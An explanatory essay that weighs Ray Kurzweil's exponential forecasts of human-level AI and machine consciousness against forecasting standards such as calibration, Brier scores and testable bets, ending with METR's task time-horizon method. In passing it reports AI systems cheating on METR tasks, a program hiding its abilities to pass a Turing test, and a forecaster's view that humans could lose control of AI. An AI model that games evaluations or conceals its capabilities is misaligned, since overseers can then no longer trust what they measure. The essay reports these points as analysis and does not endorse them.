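# Judging long-range forecasts that extend exponential trends to transformative technology and machine consciousness

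## The argument from exponential curves to conscious machines

Extrapolation means estimating future values by continuing a pattern fitted to past data. Most forecasters who use it look a few years ahead, but some extend curves of technical progress over decades and conclude that machines will match human intelligence, become conscious and transform society by a specific date. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of text- and speech-recognition systems who now works at Google. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and an upheaval around 2045 that he calls the Singularity.

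Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date for human-level AI in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he added 2045, and kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). In a Science Friday radio interview that summer, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said human-level AI would probably come sooner than 2029 but did not change the date.

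Kurzweil's earlier date, 2029, is tied to the Turing test. Human judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass by then, as John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). The event predicted for 2045, the Singularity, is less precisely defined. In 2005 Kurzweil described it as a period of technical change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In the 2024 book it is the point at which people merge with AI by adding layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to their own brains.

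### Exponential growth and how to read it

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount each period, and exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor each period. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical chapter on Kurzweil from 2025, Adam Becker compares a saver who puts aside a dollar a day with one who starts with a dollar in an account that doubles daily. On day 3 they have $3 and $4. On day 11 they have $11 and just over $1,000, and on day 31 they have $31 and more than $1 billion.

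Most of the arithmetic in long-range technology forecasting requires only the doubling time, which is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T years, the quantity after t years is 2^(t/T) times its starting value. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, a millionfold gain about twenty and a billionfold gain about thirty.

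Exponential growth is easy to miss early on. If lily pads double every few days until they cover a lake, they cover less than 1 percent of it seven doublings before the end. Kurzweil uses this example to explain why people underestimate technology. They judge the future by the recent pace of change, and an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a short stretch.

Forecasters usually draw such data on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by ten instead of adding ten. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years of the 1980s, when few people noticed, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years of the 1990s, when everyone did. The two rises are the same height on a logarithmic chart. But the chart also makes large departures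 from the trend look small. The vertical axis of Kurzweil's 2024 chart covers at least seventeen powers of ten, so a computer twice as good as the trend sits less than a fiftieth of the chart's height above the line.

Growth in a finite space eventually slows. Rabbits released in Australia multiply exponentially until food and room run short, and then their numbers level off. This produces an S-curve, whose early part looks just like an exponential. Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve. He includes Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and in 2001 he expected it to end no later than 2019. But he denies that computing as a whole must level off when one technology does.

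### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) bases his argument on a general theory of progress, set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argues that any evolutionary process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so its pace rises exponentially. A process that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more money and effort, which makes the growth rate itself increase. Any particular method, which Kurzweil calls a "paradigm", drives exponential growth until it has used up its potential, and then a different method takes over. He applies this theory to biological evolution and to technology, which he regards as a continuation of biological evolution.

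*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, expresses the idea in equations for computing. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, W becomes a "double exponential", a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

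The exponential result depends almost entirely on the second equation. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, W would grow roughly as the square of elapsed time, which is far slower than any exponential. If the rate were proportional to the square of computing power, W would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil considers this last case and sets it aside because infinite knowledge is hard to reconcile with finite matter and energy, and because the data look to him like a double exponential. The equations therefore offer a plausible feedback explanation for a trend he had already read from the chart, but they do not independently establish that growth must be exponential.

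The evidence from biology is weaker still. For milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web, Kurzweil plots the time to the next milestone against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales, and gets a fairly straight line. He repeats this with fifteen lists from different sources. *Machines of Loving Grace* correctly objects in a caption that the plot is a linear countdown to the present drawn on a logarithmic scale. People remember and record recent events more than ancient ones, and any list with fewer events further back will tend to produce such a line.

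### Six premises

Neither the curve nor the law mentions consciousness. To get from computing prices to conscious machines and a transformed society, the argument needs several more steps. Laid out in full, it runs like this:

1. Computing per dollar has grown exponentially for about a century.
2. When one technology stalls, new ones will carry the trend on.
3. The trend will therefore reach the computing power of a human brain in a year that forecasters can calculate.
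4. The software needed for human-level intelligence will follow.
5. A machine that does what a brain does will be conscious, or people will accept it as conscious.
6. Society will then be transformed.

Premise 1 requires historical records of machines' cost and speed, and those records are good. According to Kurzweil in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and now buys about half a trillion. That is a 75-quadrillionfold gain, or 56 doublings in roughly 84 years, one every eighteen months on average.

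Kurzweil's descriptions of the curve's shape differ, though. In 2001 he plotted 49 machines and stressed that the line on the logarithmic chart bent upwards. His Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine* gives a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year by the time of writing. In the 2024 interview he called the line "absolutely straight", which would mean a constant doubling time and no double exponential. There is good evidence for the simple exponential, but much less for the acceleration on top of it.

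The evidence for premise 2 comes partly from history and partly from engineering. Kurzweil counts five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The four transitions between them all took place in one industry, which is a short record for inferring a law. A forecaster also needs to know what the next technology is and whether it will work at a competitive price. In 2001 Kurzweil proposed three-dimensional circuits and named carbon nanotubes as one way to build them. Computing per dollar kept rising past 2019, by which time he expected Moore's law to have ended. This supports the premise, even though the pace fell short of his forecast.

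Premise 3 uses neuroscience to estimate the computing power that the curve must reach. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The 2005 book estimates that reproducing what each brain region does would take about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that simulating the behaviour of every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. Kurzweil used the lower estimate to calculate that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

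The right figure depends on how much of the brain's detail matters to thinking, which can't be determined from a price chart. In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil put the requirement at about a trillion calculations a second, one ten-thousandth of his lower estimate from 2005, and still arrived at 2029. He may have misspoken. If he meant the figure literally, two dollars' worth of current hardware would already be enough, and he would need another basis for the 2029 date.

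Premise 4 concerns software. Kurzweil has always said that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and the best evidence about software is what programs can do, together with an explanation of why they improve. In 2005 his explanation was reverse engineering of the brain. He said that scanning resolution was doubling every year, that models of brain regions were following close behind, and that effective software models of human intelligence would be ready by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction of the book's argument, found that the argument treats software progress as fast but never measures its speed in years or compares it with the speed of hardware progress. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, objected that understanding the brain gets harder as it advances, which he called the complexity brake.

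By 2024 Kurzweil was making a different argument from the one that first produced the date. He argued that neural networks with many layers, an idea from the 1960s, became practical once computing was cheap enough to train them on many examples. By his figures, the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. This argument supports premise 4 better than the brain-scanning argument did, because it ties software progress to the quantity on the chart and because the resulting systems work.

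No curve supports premise 5, which combines two claims that need separate evidence because people could accept a machine that feels nothing or reject one that does feel. Showing that a machine is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience, would require a theory of consciousness or at least some agreed signs of it. Showing that people will accept a machine as conscious would require surveys and some history of how such opinions change. Kurzweil's forecasts mostly concern behaviour and acceptance. According to *Kurzweil’s law* (2001), a magazine-style profile, he predicted in the 1999 book that computers with sophisticated emotions would demand civil rights, and in 2005 he wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological".

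People close to the technology disagree about this premise. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects a large share of researchers, perhaps most, to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. His forecast is about researchers' opinions, not about whether the systems will be conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says flatly that AIs are not conscious and must remain so. Suleyman also praised Kurzweil's 2024 book on its cover as essential reading for "our exponential times", so someone can evidently take the curves seriously and still reject premise 5.

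Premise 6 needs a different kind of evidence, about how quickly firms, governments and households adopt a technology and what holds them back. It can also be true without premise 5, since machines without conscious experience could still do most of the work in an economy. Kurzweil bases his 2045 date on hardware alone. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines then add 10²⁶ calculations a second, about as much as all living human brains together. Kurzweil places the Singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when a year's production is a billion times greater.

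AI Impacts could not find a reason why society should stay recognisable after the first threshold but not after the second, and it is hard to think of one. The factor of a billion looks like a margin of safety. It makes some sense as an upper bound on when something drastic should have happened, but 2045 then means "by this year at the latest, if the other premises hold". This is a weaker claim than readers usually take from the book.

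### Errors of level and errors of rate

Kurzweil has a good answer to critics who say that nobody knows the computing power of the brain. In 2001 he wrote that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years. If computing per dollar doubles every year and the brain turns out to need a thousand times more computing than he assumed, the date moves by about ten years, because a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. That is a tolerable error for a forecast of this size.

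An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date far more. A millionfold gain takes twenty doublings, which is 20 years if each doubling takes one year and 40 if each takes two. Getting the rate wrong by a factor of two therefore shifts the date by twenty years, compared with ten years for the thousandfold error in the level. The shift from a wrong rate also grows with the length of the forecast, because it multiplies the whole waiting time, while a wrong level adds a fixed delay.

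Kurzweil's own numbers contain such an error. The formula in the 2005 appendix implies that computing per dollar would grow about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil reports a gain of about 11,200-fold, with a doubling time of about sixteen months instead of the 2005 book's twelve or so. At the slower rate, $1,000 bought roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 2023, a twentieth of what the formula implied. Making up that factor of twenty at sixteen months per doubling takes nearly six more years, so $1,000 of computing would reach the lower brain estimate, 10¹⁶, around 2029 and the higher estimate, 10¹⁹, around 2042.

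Those dates are for $1,000 of hardware, and a laboratory can spend far more. The 2024 book puts a single rented machine in Google's cloud in 2023 at about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, above both estimates. So the slower rate does not refute the forecast of human-level AI by 2029, but it casts more doubt on the later dates. In Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days and would do so again within 25 years, by about 2034. To do that, it would have to double every ten months. If it doubles every sixteen months, the same gain takes 40 years, until about 2049.

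Forecasts drawn from AI capability trends now use the same reasoning with a different quantity, such as the length of task an AI system can complete, which the research organisation METR calls its time horizon. The forecaster fits a straight line on a logarithmic chart, chooses a threshold (a month of skilled human work, say) and reads off the year when the line crosses it. Task length is a much closer measure of ability than calculations per dollar, so these forecasts don't need the brain estimate and depend less on premise 4. The forecaster still has to assume that the trend continues, and still needs premises 5 and 6 to add consciousness or social upheaval to the forecast. The doubling time matters just as much. A thousandfold increase in task length takes five years if the length doubles every six months, and ten if it doubles every year.

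## What a forecast must state before it can be tested

A year read off a chart can't be tested as a forecast until the forecaster also states the event, how probable it is by that year, and how people will decide whether it happened. The forecast must also be compared with a baseline forecast from a simple rule that anyone could have applied, such as "no change" or "same rate as before". Otherwise, a correct forecast may only mean that the question was easy.

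Long-range forecasters have seldom supplied all of this. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts, considered scoring some himself, and commissioned a new study from a team with unusually transparent methods. He gives seven reasons why he learned little from these efforts.

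Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Another from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 can be compared with the actual figure.

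Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the checkers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, or they used words like "likely", which readers interpret very differently.

The forecasts also usually lacked a baseline for comparison. Muehlhauser suggests polling educated people at the time of the forecast, or extending the previous trend in a straight line. Random guessing can also be a baseline if each question has a fixed set of possible answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock set his experts' questions this way, so he knew how often random guesses would be right.

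Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never went back to check the forecasts. Where one forecasting method beat another, nobody had assigned forecasters to methods at random, so the cause of the difference was unclear. Results from one kind of question may also not apply to another. Tetlock's work avoids most of these faults, but his later project mostly asked about events one to six months away. When he published his earlier project in 2005, only a few of its ten-year forecasts and none of its 25-year forecasts had reached their end dates.

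So in 2019 it was largely unknown whether long-range forecasts were accurate. Muehlhauser complains that people on both sides argue from anecdotes. Neither a list of Kurzweil's correct predictions nor a list of famous failures can show whether forecasting decades ahead works.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance will happen. The Brier score measures calibration together with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

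Suppose that seven out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 70 percent chance gets a Brier score of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, where lower is better. A bolder forecaster who gave each 95 percent scores (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.27. This is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent every time, which takes no knowledge. Good calibration doesn't guarantee the best score either. The 70 percent forecaster was perfectly calibrated, but someone who gave 90 percent to the seven events that happened and 10 percent to the other three would score far better, at 0.01.

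The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Muehlhauser notes that some forecasting studies used scoring rules that did not reliably reward honesty.

A single event is almost no evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. If Kurzweil gave human-level AI by 2029 a 90 percent probability, his Brier score would be 0.01 if it arrived by then and 0.81 if it didn't. Neither score would show whether his 90 percent forecasts come true nine times out of ten, because checking that takes dozens of forecasts with stated probabilities.

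### Kinds of prediction and kinds of support

How to score a claim depends on what kind of claim it is. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort AI predictions into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000.
- Scenarios are conditional, such as the claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap and easily copied.
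- Plans claim that a particular method will work, such as building AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it.
- Issues and metastatements are claims about problems facing the field, including arguments that AI is impossible.

Kurzweil's argument mixes these types. His dates are timelines, the social transformation is a scenario that depends on human-level AI arriving, and reverse engineering the brain was a plan. Only the dates have a deadline. Nobody can score a scenario until its condition comes true, or a plan until someone tries it.

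Armstrong and colleagues also list six kinds of support for a prediction. A causal model derives the outcome from the factors that produce it. A non-causal model, such as Moore's law, extends a pattern without explaining it. The outside view predicts how a case will behave from how similar-looking cases behaved. The other three are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Most predictions combine several. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil used the outside view to put biological evolution, technology and computing in one category, then built a causal model on that grouping and used Moore's law as an input. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the resulting predictions rest mainly on Kurzweil's own expertise. That seems fair, since grouping evolution with computing is itself a judgement.

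Even a philosophical argument can yield a testable prediction. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that AI is impossible, because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. The argument sets no limit on what a machine could do in practice, so no machine's performance could refute it. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction from it, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. A prediction extracted this way usually rules out less than the original argument seemed to. They warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim or understating one's own when extracting predictions.

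### A bet with written terms

Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor shows how much detail it takes to define an event. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) requires three judges to each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. A session has at least three trials. All the candidates may invent their life stories. No participant may use machine intelligence to enhance their own, which stops a judge from using one AI to identify another.

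To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. A committee fills in the details, with one member from each side and a third whom those two choose. If a computer passes before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins and the $20,000 goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. Otherwise, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to the bet's official page, Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002).

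Even these terms omit how many of the three or more trials the computer must pass. The panel of three judges is also small. If each judge independently had a 30 percent chance of mistaking the computer for a person, it would win the vote in about 22 percent of trials. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but Kurzweil needs only one successful test before the deadline and can call for extra sessions if he finds the money. The bet also has no stated probability. Accepting an even bet shows at most that each man thought he was more likely than not to win.

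Kurzweil's bet that an AI will pass the Turing Test is open until the end of 2029. Barnett (2020) put the question to forecasters on the website Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they have given Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

Other people have declared the Turing test passed on easier terms. In 2014 the organisers of one contest said that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed, but Kurzweil did not claim victory, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). The evidence is much stronger now. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which people chatted with a human and a language model at the same time for five minutes, then judged which one was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to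 play a character, and 36 percent of the time without that instruction. The main result held in fifteen-minute conversations.

But when Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), only one participant mistook the language model for a person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish in which judges answered correctly in 17 of 36 games, answered wrongly in 16 and were undecided in 3. That result met the preregistered criterion for a pass, but 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges were moderately better than chance.

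None of these experiments used the bet's rules. If Kurzweil had predicted only that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", he could claim success today and a critic could deny it, and both could cite published results.

Precise terms can also stop being useful. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a University of Cambridge AI centre, notes that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. Kurzweil points out that a program would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because solving any maths problem instantly would give it away. A computer could therefore lose the bet by failing to imitate a person, even if it outperformed people at most other things.

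### Rewriting a vague forecast

"Machines will exceed human intelligence" is much harder to score. It has no date and no probability. It also leaves open which humans the machines must exceed (the average person, the best expert or everyone together) and at what. Here is one version that people could score:

> There is a 60 percent probability that, by 31 December 2032, a single AI system will do better than the median experienced professional on at least 90 percent of 200 tasks. The organisers will draw the tasks at random from a published list of office work and give the professionals and the system the same tools and time. Judges will compare the results without knowing who produced them. A three-person panel, chosen as in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, will announce the outcome by 30 June 2033. If nobody runs the comparison, the forecast is void.

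The forecast still needs a baseline. Suppose the best system beats the median professional on 30 percent of these tasks at the end of 2026, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Continuing that gain of five points a year gives 60 percent at the end of 2032, well short of 90, so the forecaster is predicting an acceleration and would earn credit for being right. If the figures were 50 and 40 percent, continuing the gain of ten points a year would give 90 percent by the end of 2030, and the forecast would be more cautious than the baseline.

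Office tasks may well leave out much of what people mean by intelligence, but a critic can say so now and propose other tasks before anyone knows the result. Forecasters could also keep the loose wording and let human judges decide later. Muehlhauser thinks this could make almost any forecast scorable, though it would often cost too much. "Machines will be conscious" is harder to make testable by either method. In the arguments that Kapor and Kurzweil published with their bet, Kurzweil concedes that every objective test for subjective experience has philosophical assumptions built into it.

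### Testing a distant forecast early

We can start testing a forecast for 2045 in the next few years if the reasoning behind it also implies events in that period. These earlier predictions help us judge the forecast only if rival views predict something different.

A machine's win at the quiz show Jeopardy! does little to decide between Kurzweil and Kapor, because it fits both men's views. Kurzweil writes in the 2024 book that passing the Turing test by 2029 required a wide range of intellectual achievements by 2020, and lists Jeopardy! and the board game Go among those that AI has since mastered. But Kapor had already accepted in 2002 that a machine might win Jeopardy! or get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, because both rely on recalling facts.

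Kapor took a bigger risk when he argued that a machine educated by reading would fail to fool a smart judge who asked about human life. His reasons were that people learn mainly from experience and that most of this knowledge never gets written down. Language models learn mostly from text, and in the San Diego experiments they fooled judges through tone, humour and human-like mistakes more than through knowledge. This result counts against Kapor's argument far more than Jeopardy! does. He could still turn out to be right about two-hour interviews with judges who know what to ask.

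Current forecasters face the same problem. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects far more in 2027, so neither achievement would count against his forecast or Erdil's. The full automation of AI research would be a better test, because Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, while Erdil's median date is 2040.

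### Extraordinary claims and likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence under one view divided by its probability under another. Suppose the probability of full automation of AI research in 2027 is 55 percent on Kokotajlo's view and 5 percent on Erdil's (the 5 is only a guess for illustration). If it happens, the ratio is 55/5, or 11 to 1 in Kokotajlo's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 95/45, or about 2 to 1 in Erdil's favour, which is only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's view.

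The same arithmetic gives an exact meaning to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and they change by a simple rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A claim with a prior probability of 1 percent has odds of 1 to 99. Raising it to 50 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, and raising it to 90 percent takes a ratio of 891. A claim that starts at 50 percent needs a ratio of only 9 to reach 90 percent. In this sense, extraordinary claims do require extraordinary evidence, but no single piece of it has to be spectacular. Three independent pieces with a ratio of 5 each multiply to 125, which is enough to raise a claim from 1 percent to above 50 percent. The ratios of three charts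 of falling chip prices wouldn't multiply this way, because the charts largely show the same fact.

The maxim doesn't define "extraordinary". People often apply the word to any claim that sounds strange, even one with decent prior odds. A better starting point is how often comparable forecasts came true, although people can reasonably disagree about which forecasts are comparable. Sceptics need a prior as well, because anyone who claims that a century-old trend will break before a given date, or that no machine will ever match a person, is also making a forecast and should have to support it.

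Kurzweil's best-documented evidence, the huge fall in the price of computing, does badly on this measure. That fall is almost as likely if human-level AI arrives in 2060 as if it arrives in 2029. In 2002 Kapor doubted that information processing captures everything the brain does, but he didn't dispute the growth of hardware. So even if the price data are accurate, their likelihood ratio on the question that divided the two men is not far above 1. Achievements that sceptics had called unlikely have much higher ratios.

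### Believing a forecast and preparing for it

People insure their houses against fires that they don't expect. Preparing for an event makes sense when the expected saving exceeds the cost, or p × r × L > C, where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, r is the fraction of that loss that preparation would prevent, and C is the cost of preparing. For example, a $1 billion plan that would prevent half of a $100 billion loss is worth its cost if the probability exceeds 2 percent. Someone who wants the plan has to show that the probability is that high, which takes far less evidence than showing that the event will probably happen.

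Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20 percent. Patel reports that both think society needs a serious plan in either case. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, whereas Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially. A pause would require giving up far more than a plan would, so the gap between 20 and 50 percent could matter to that decision, although the two also disagree about how well future AI systems would treat people.

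This reasoning is easy to abuse. If the imagined loss is large enough, almost any probability seems to justify almost any precaution, including precautions that conflict. A pause might prevent a disaster, for instance, but it might also delay medical treatments that would have saved many lives. Forecasters who ask for costly preparation therefore still have to defend their probability and show that the precaution would work.

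## What the curve measures

A forecaster can state an event, a date and a probability clearly and still support the forecast with a chart of something else. Forecasters often can't directly measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Kurzweil uses calculations per dollar as a proxy for machine intelligence, and schools use exam marks as one for learning.

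Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what people say it measures. An exam has high construct validity if pupils who understand the subject better get higher marks, and it loses some if teachers start drilling pupils on old papers. Marks could then rise in a perfectly straight line for years while understanding stayed the same. A good fit on a chart shows only that the proxy has followed a pattern. The forecaster also has to show that the proxy tracks the target and will still track it at values nobody has seen yet. (Consciousness doesn't even have an agreed proxy, so nobody can draw its curve.)

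### Milestones in evolution and history

On Kurzweil's chart of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, the position of every point depends on which events somebody chose to list and how they dated them. This makes the chart's nearly straight line weak evidence for the steady acceleration he sees in it.

The choice of events can by itself create the appearance of acceleration. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, but that the chance of a historian listing one is inversely proportional to its age. An event from 10,000 years ago is a tenth as likely to make the list as one from 1,000 years ago. At age a, the list contains k/a events per year, where k is a constant, so the typical gap between them is a/k years. Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log(a) − log(k), which is a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, even though the rate of events never changed.

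The physicist Theodore Modis collected the lists behind the chart and acknowledges their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One had arrived without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. One came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only one of the independent lists covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with its own dates.

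Modis grouped the 302 events into 28 "canonical milestones". The eight between 30 million and 100,000 years ago all concern apes and early humans, as one would expect of lists made by humans. The grouping is also uneven, since the first orangutan gets a milestone while DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy share one.

To measure change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change ΔC is a constant I divided by the gap Δt, or ΔC = I/Δt. Halving the gap therefore doubles the "change" by definition, without anyone measuring and comparing how much agriculture and the printing press changed the world.

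Modis fitted two curves to the results. The exponential implied new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve put the next one in 2033. The exponential forecast failed, since 2022 did not bring weekly milestones on the scale of agriculture or the printing press. The S-curve forecast may also fail, because many people would already count the language models of the early 2020s as a milestone. Modis also considers that there may have been no acceleration, and that the whole pattern may arise because memory of distant events fades.

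The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a broader complaint in *Postscript Re* (2000), asking whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. A pessimist could start with Sputnik, go on to Apollo, the space shuttle and some failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Someone in the 1960s could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage and the civil rights struggle, and predicted a moral singularity around 1969.

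Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that adding more points makes the exponential trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that a calculating device from 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. This is a good answer for computing, because anyone can look up a machine's cost and speed, and a critic who suspects cherry-picking can add the missing machines. It does not work for the milestone chart, because more lists would reduce the influence of any one person's taste but not a bias that all the list-makers share.

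The chart's time axis also makes it hard to read a date off it. The axis is logarithmic and counts back from the present, so each step to the right divides the time before the present by ten and the axis never reaches today. Kevin Drum, writing in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), extended the line anyway and found that the Singularity should already be imminent, not 40 years away. The technology writer Kevin Kelly added, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was happening then.

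In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that nobody can extend the line on the milestone charts. He wrote that the charts show only that acceleration has occurred, and that a valid projection needs an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic scale for the quantity. His case for 2029 and 2045 therefore rests on the computing data, which have such a time axis. Kelly's objection does not apply to those data, because a threshold such as the computing power of a brain stays in the same place no matter when someone draws the chart.

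### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a much better proxy, partly because outsiders can examine every step in its construction. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. This differs from how long the system runs, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

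The results up to May 2026 come from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program scores the answer. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate for those.

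An AI system then attempts each task, normally six times. METR records each run as a success or a failure, after checking for runs in which the system cheated. It fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β reflects how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At the 50 percent point, p/(1 − p) equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, a system with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 would have a horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its predicted success rate would be 65 percent on a task half that long and 35 percent on one twice as long. Its horizon at 80 percent reliability would be 26 minutes.

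Finally, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. It does not use the dates to fit the curves, so the method does not build in exponential growth, unlike Modis's definition of change, which builds in acceleration.

The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

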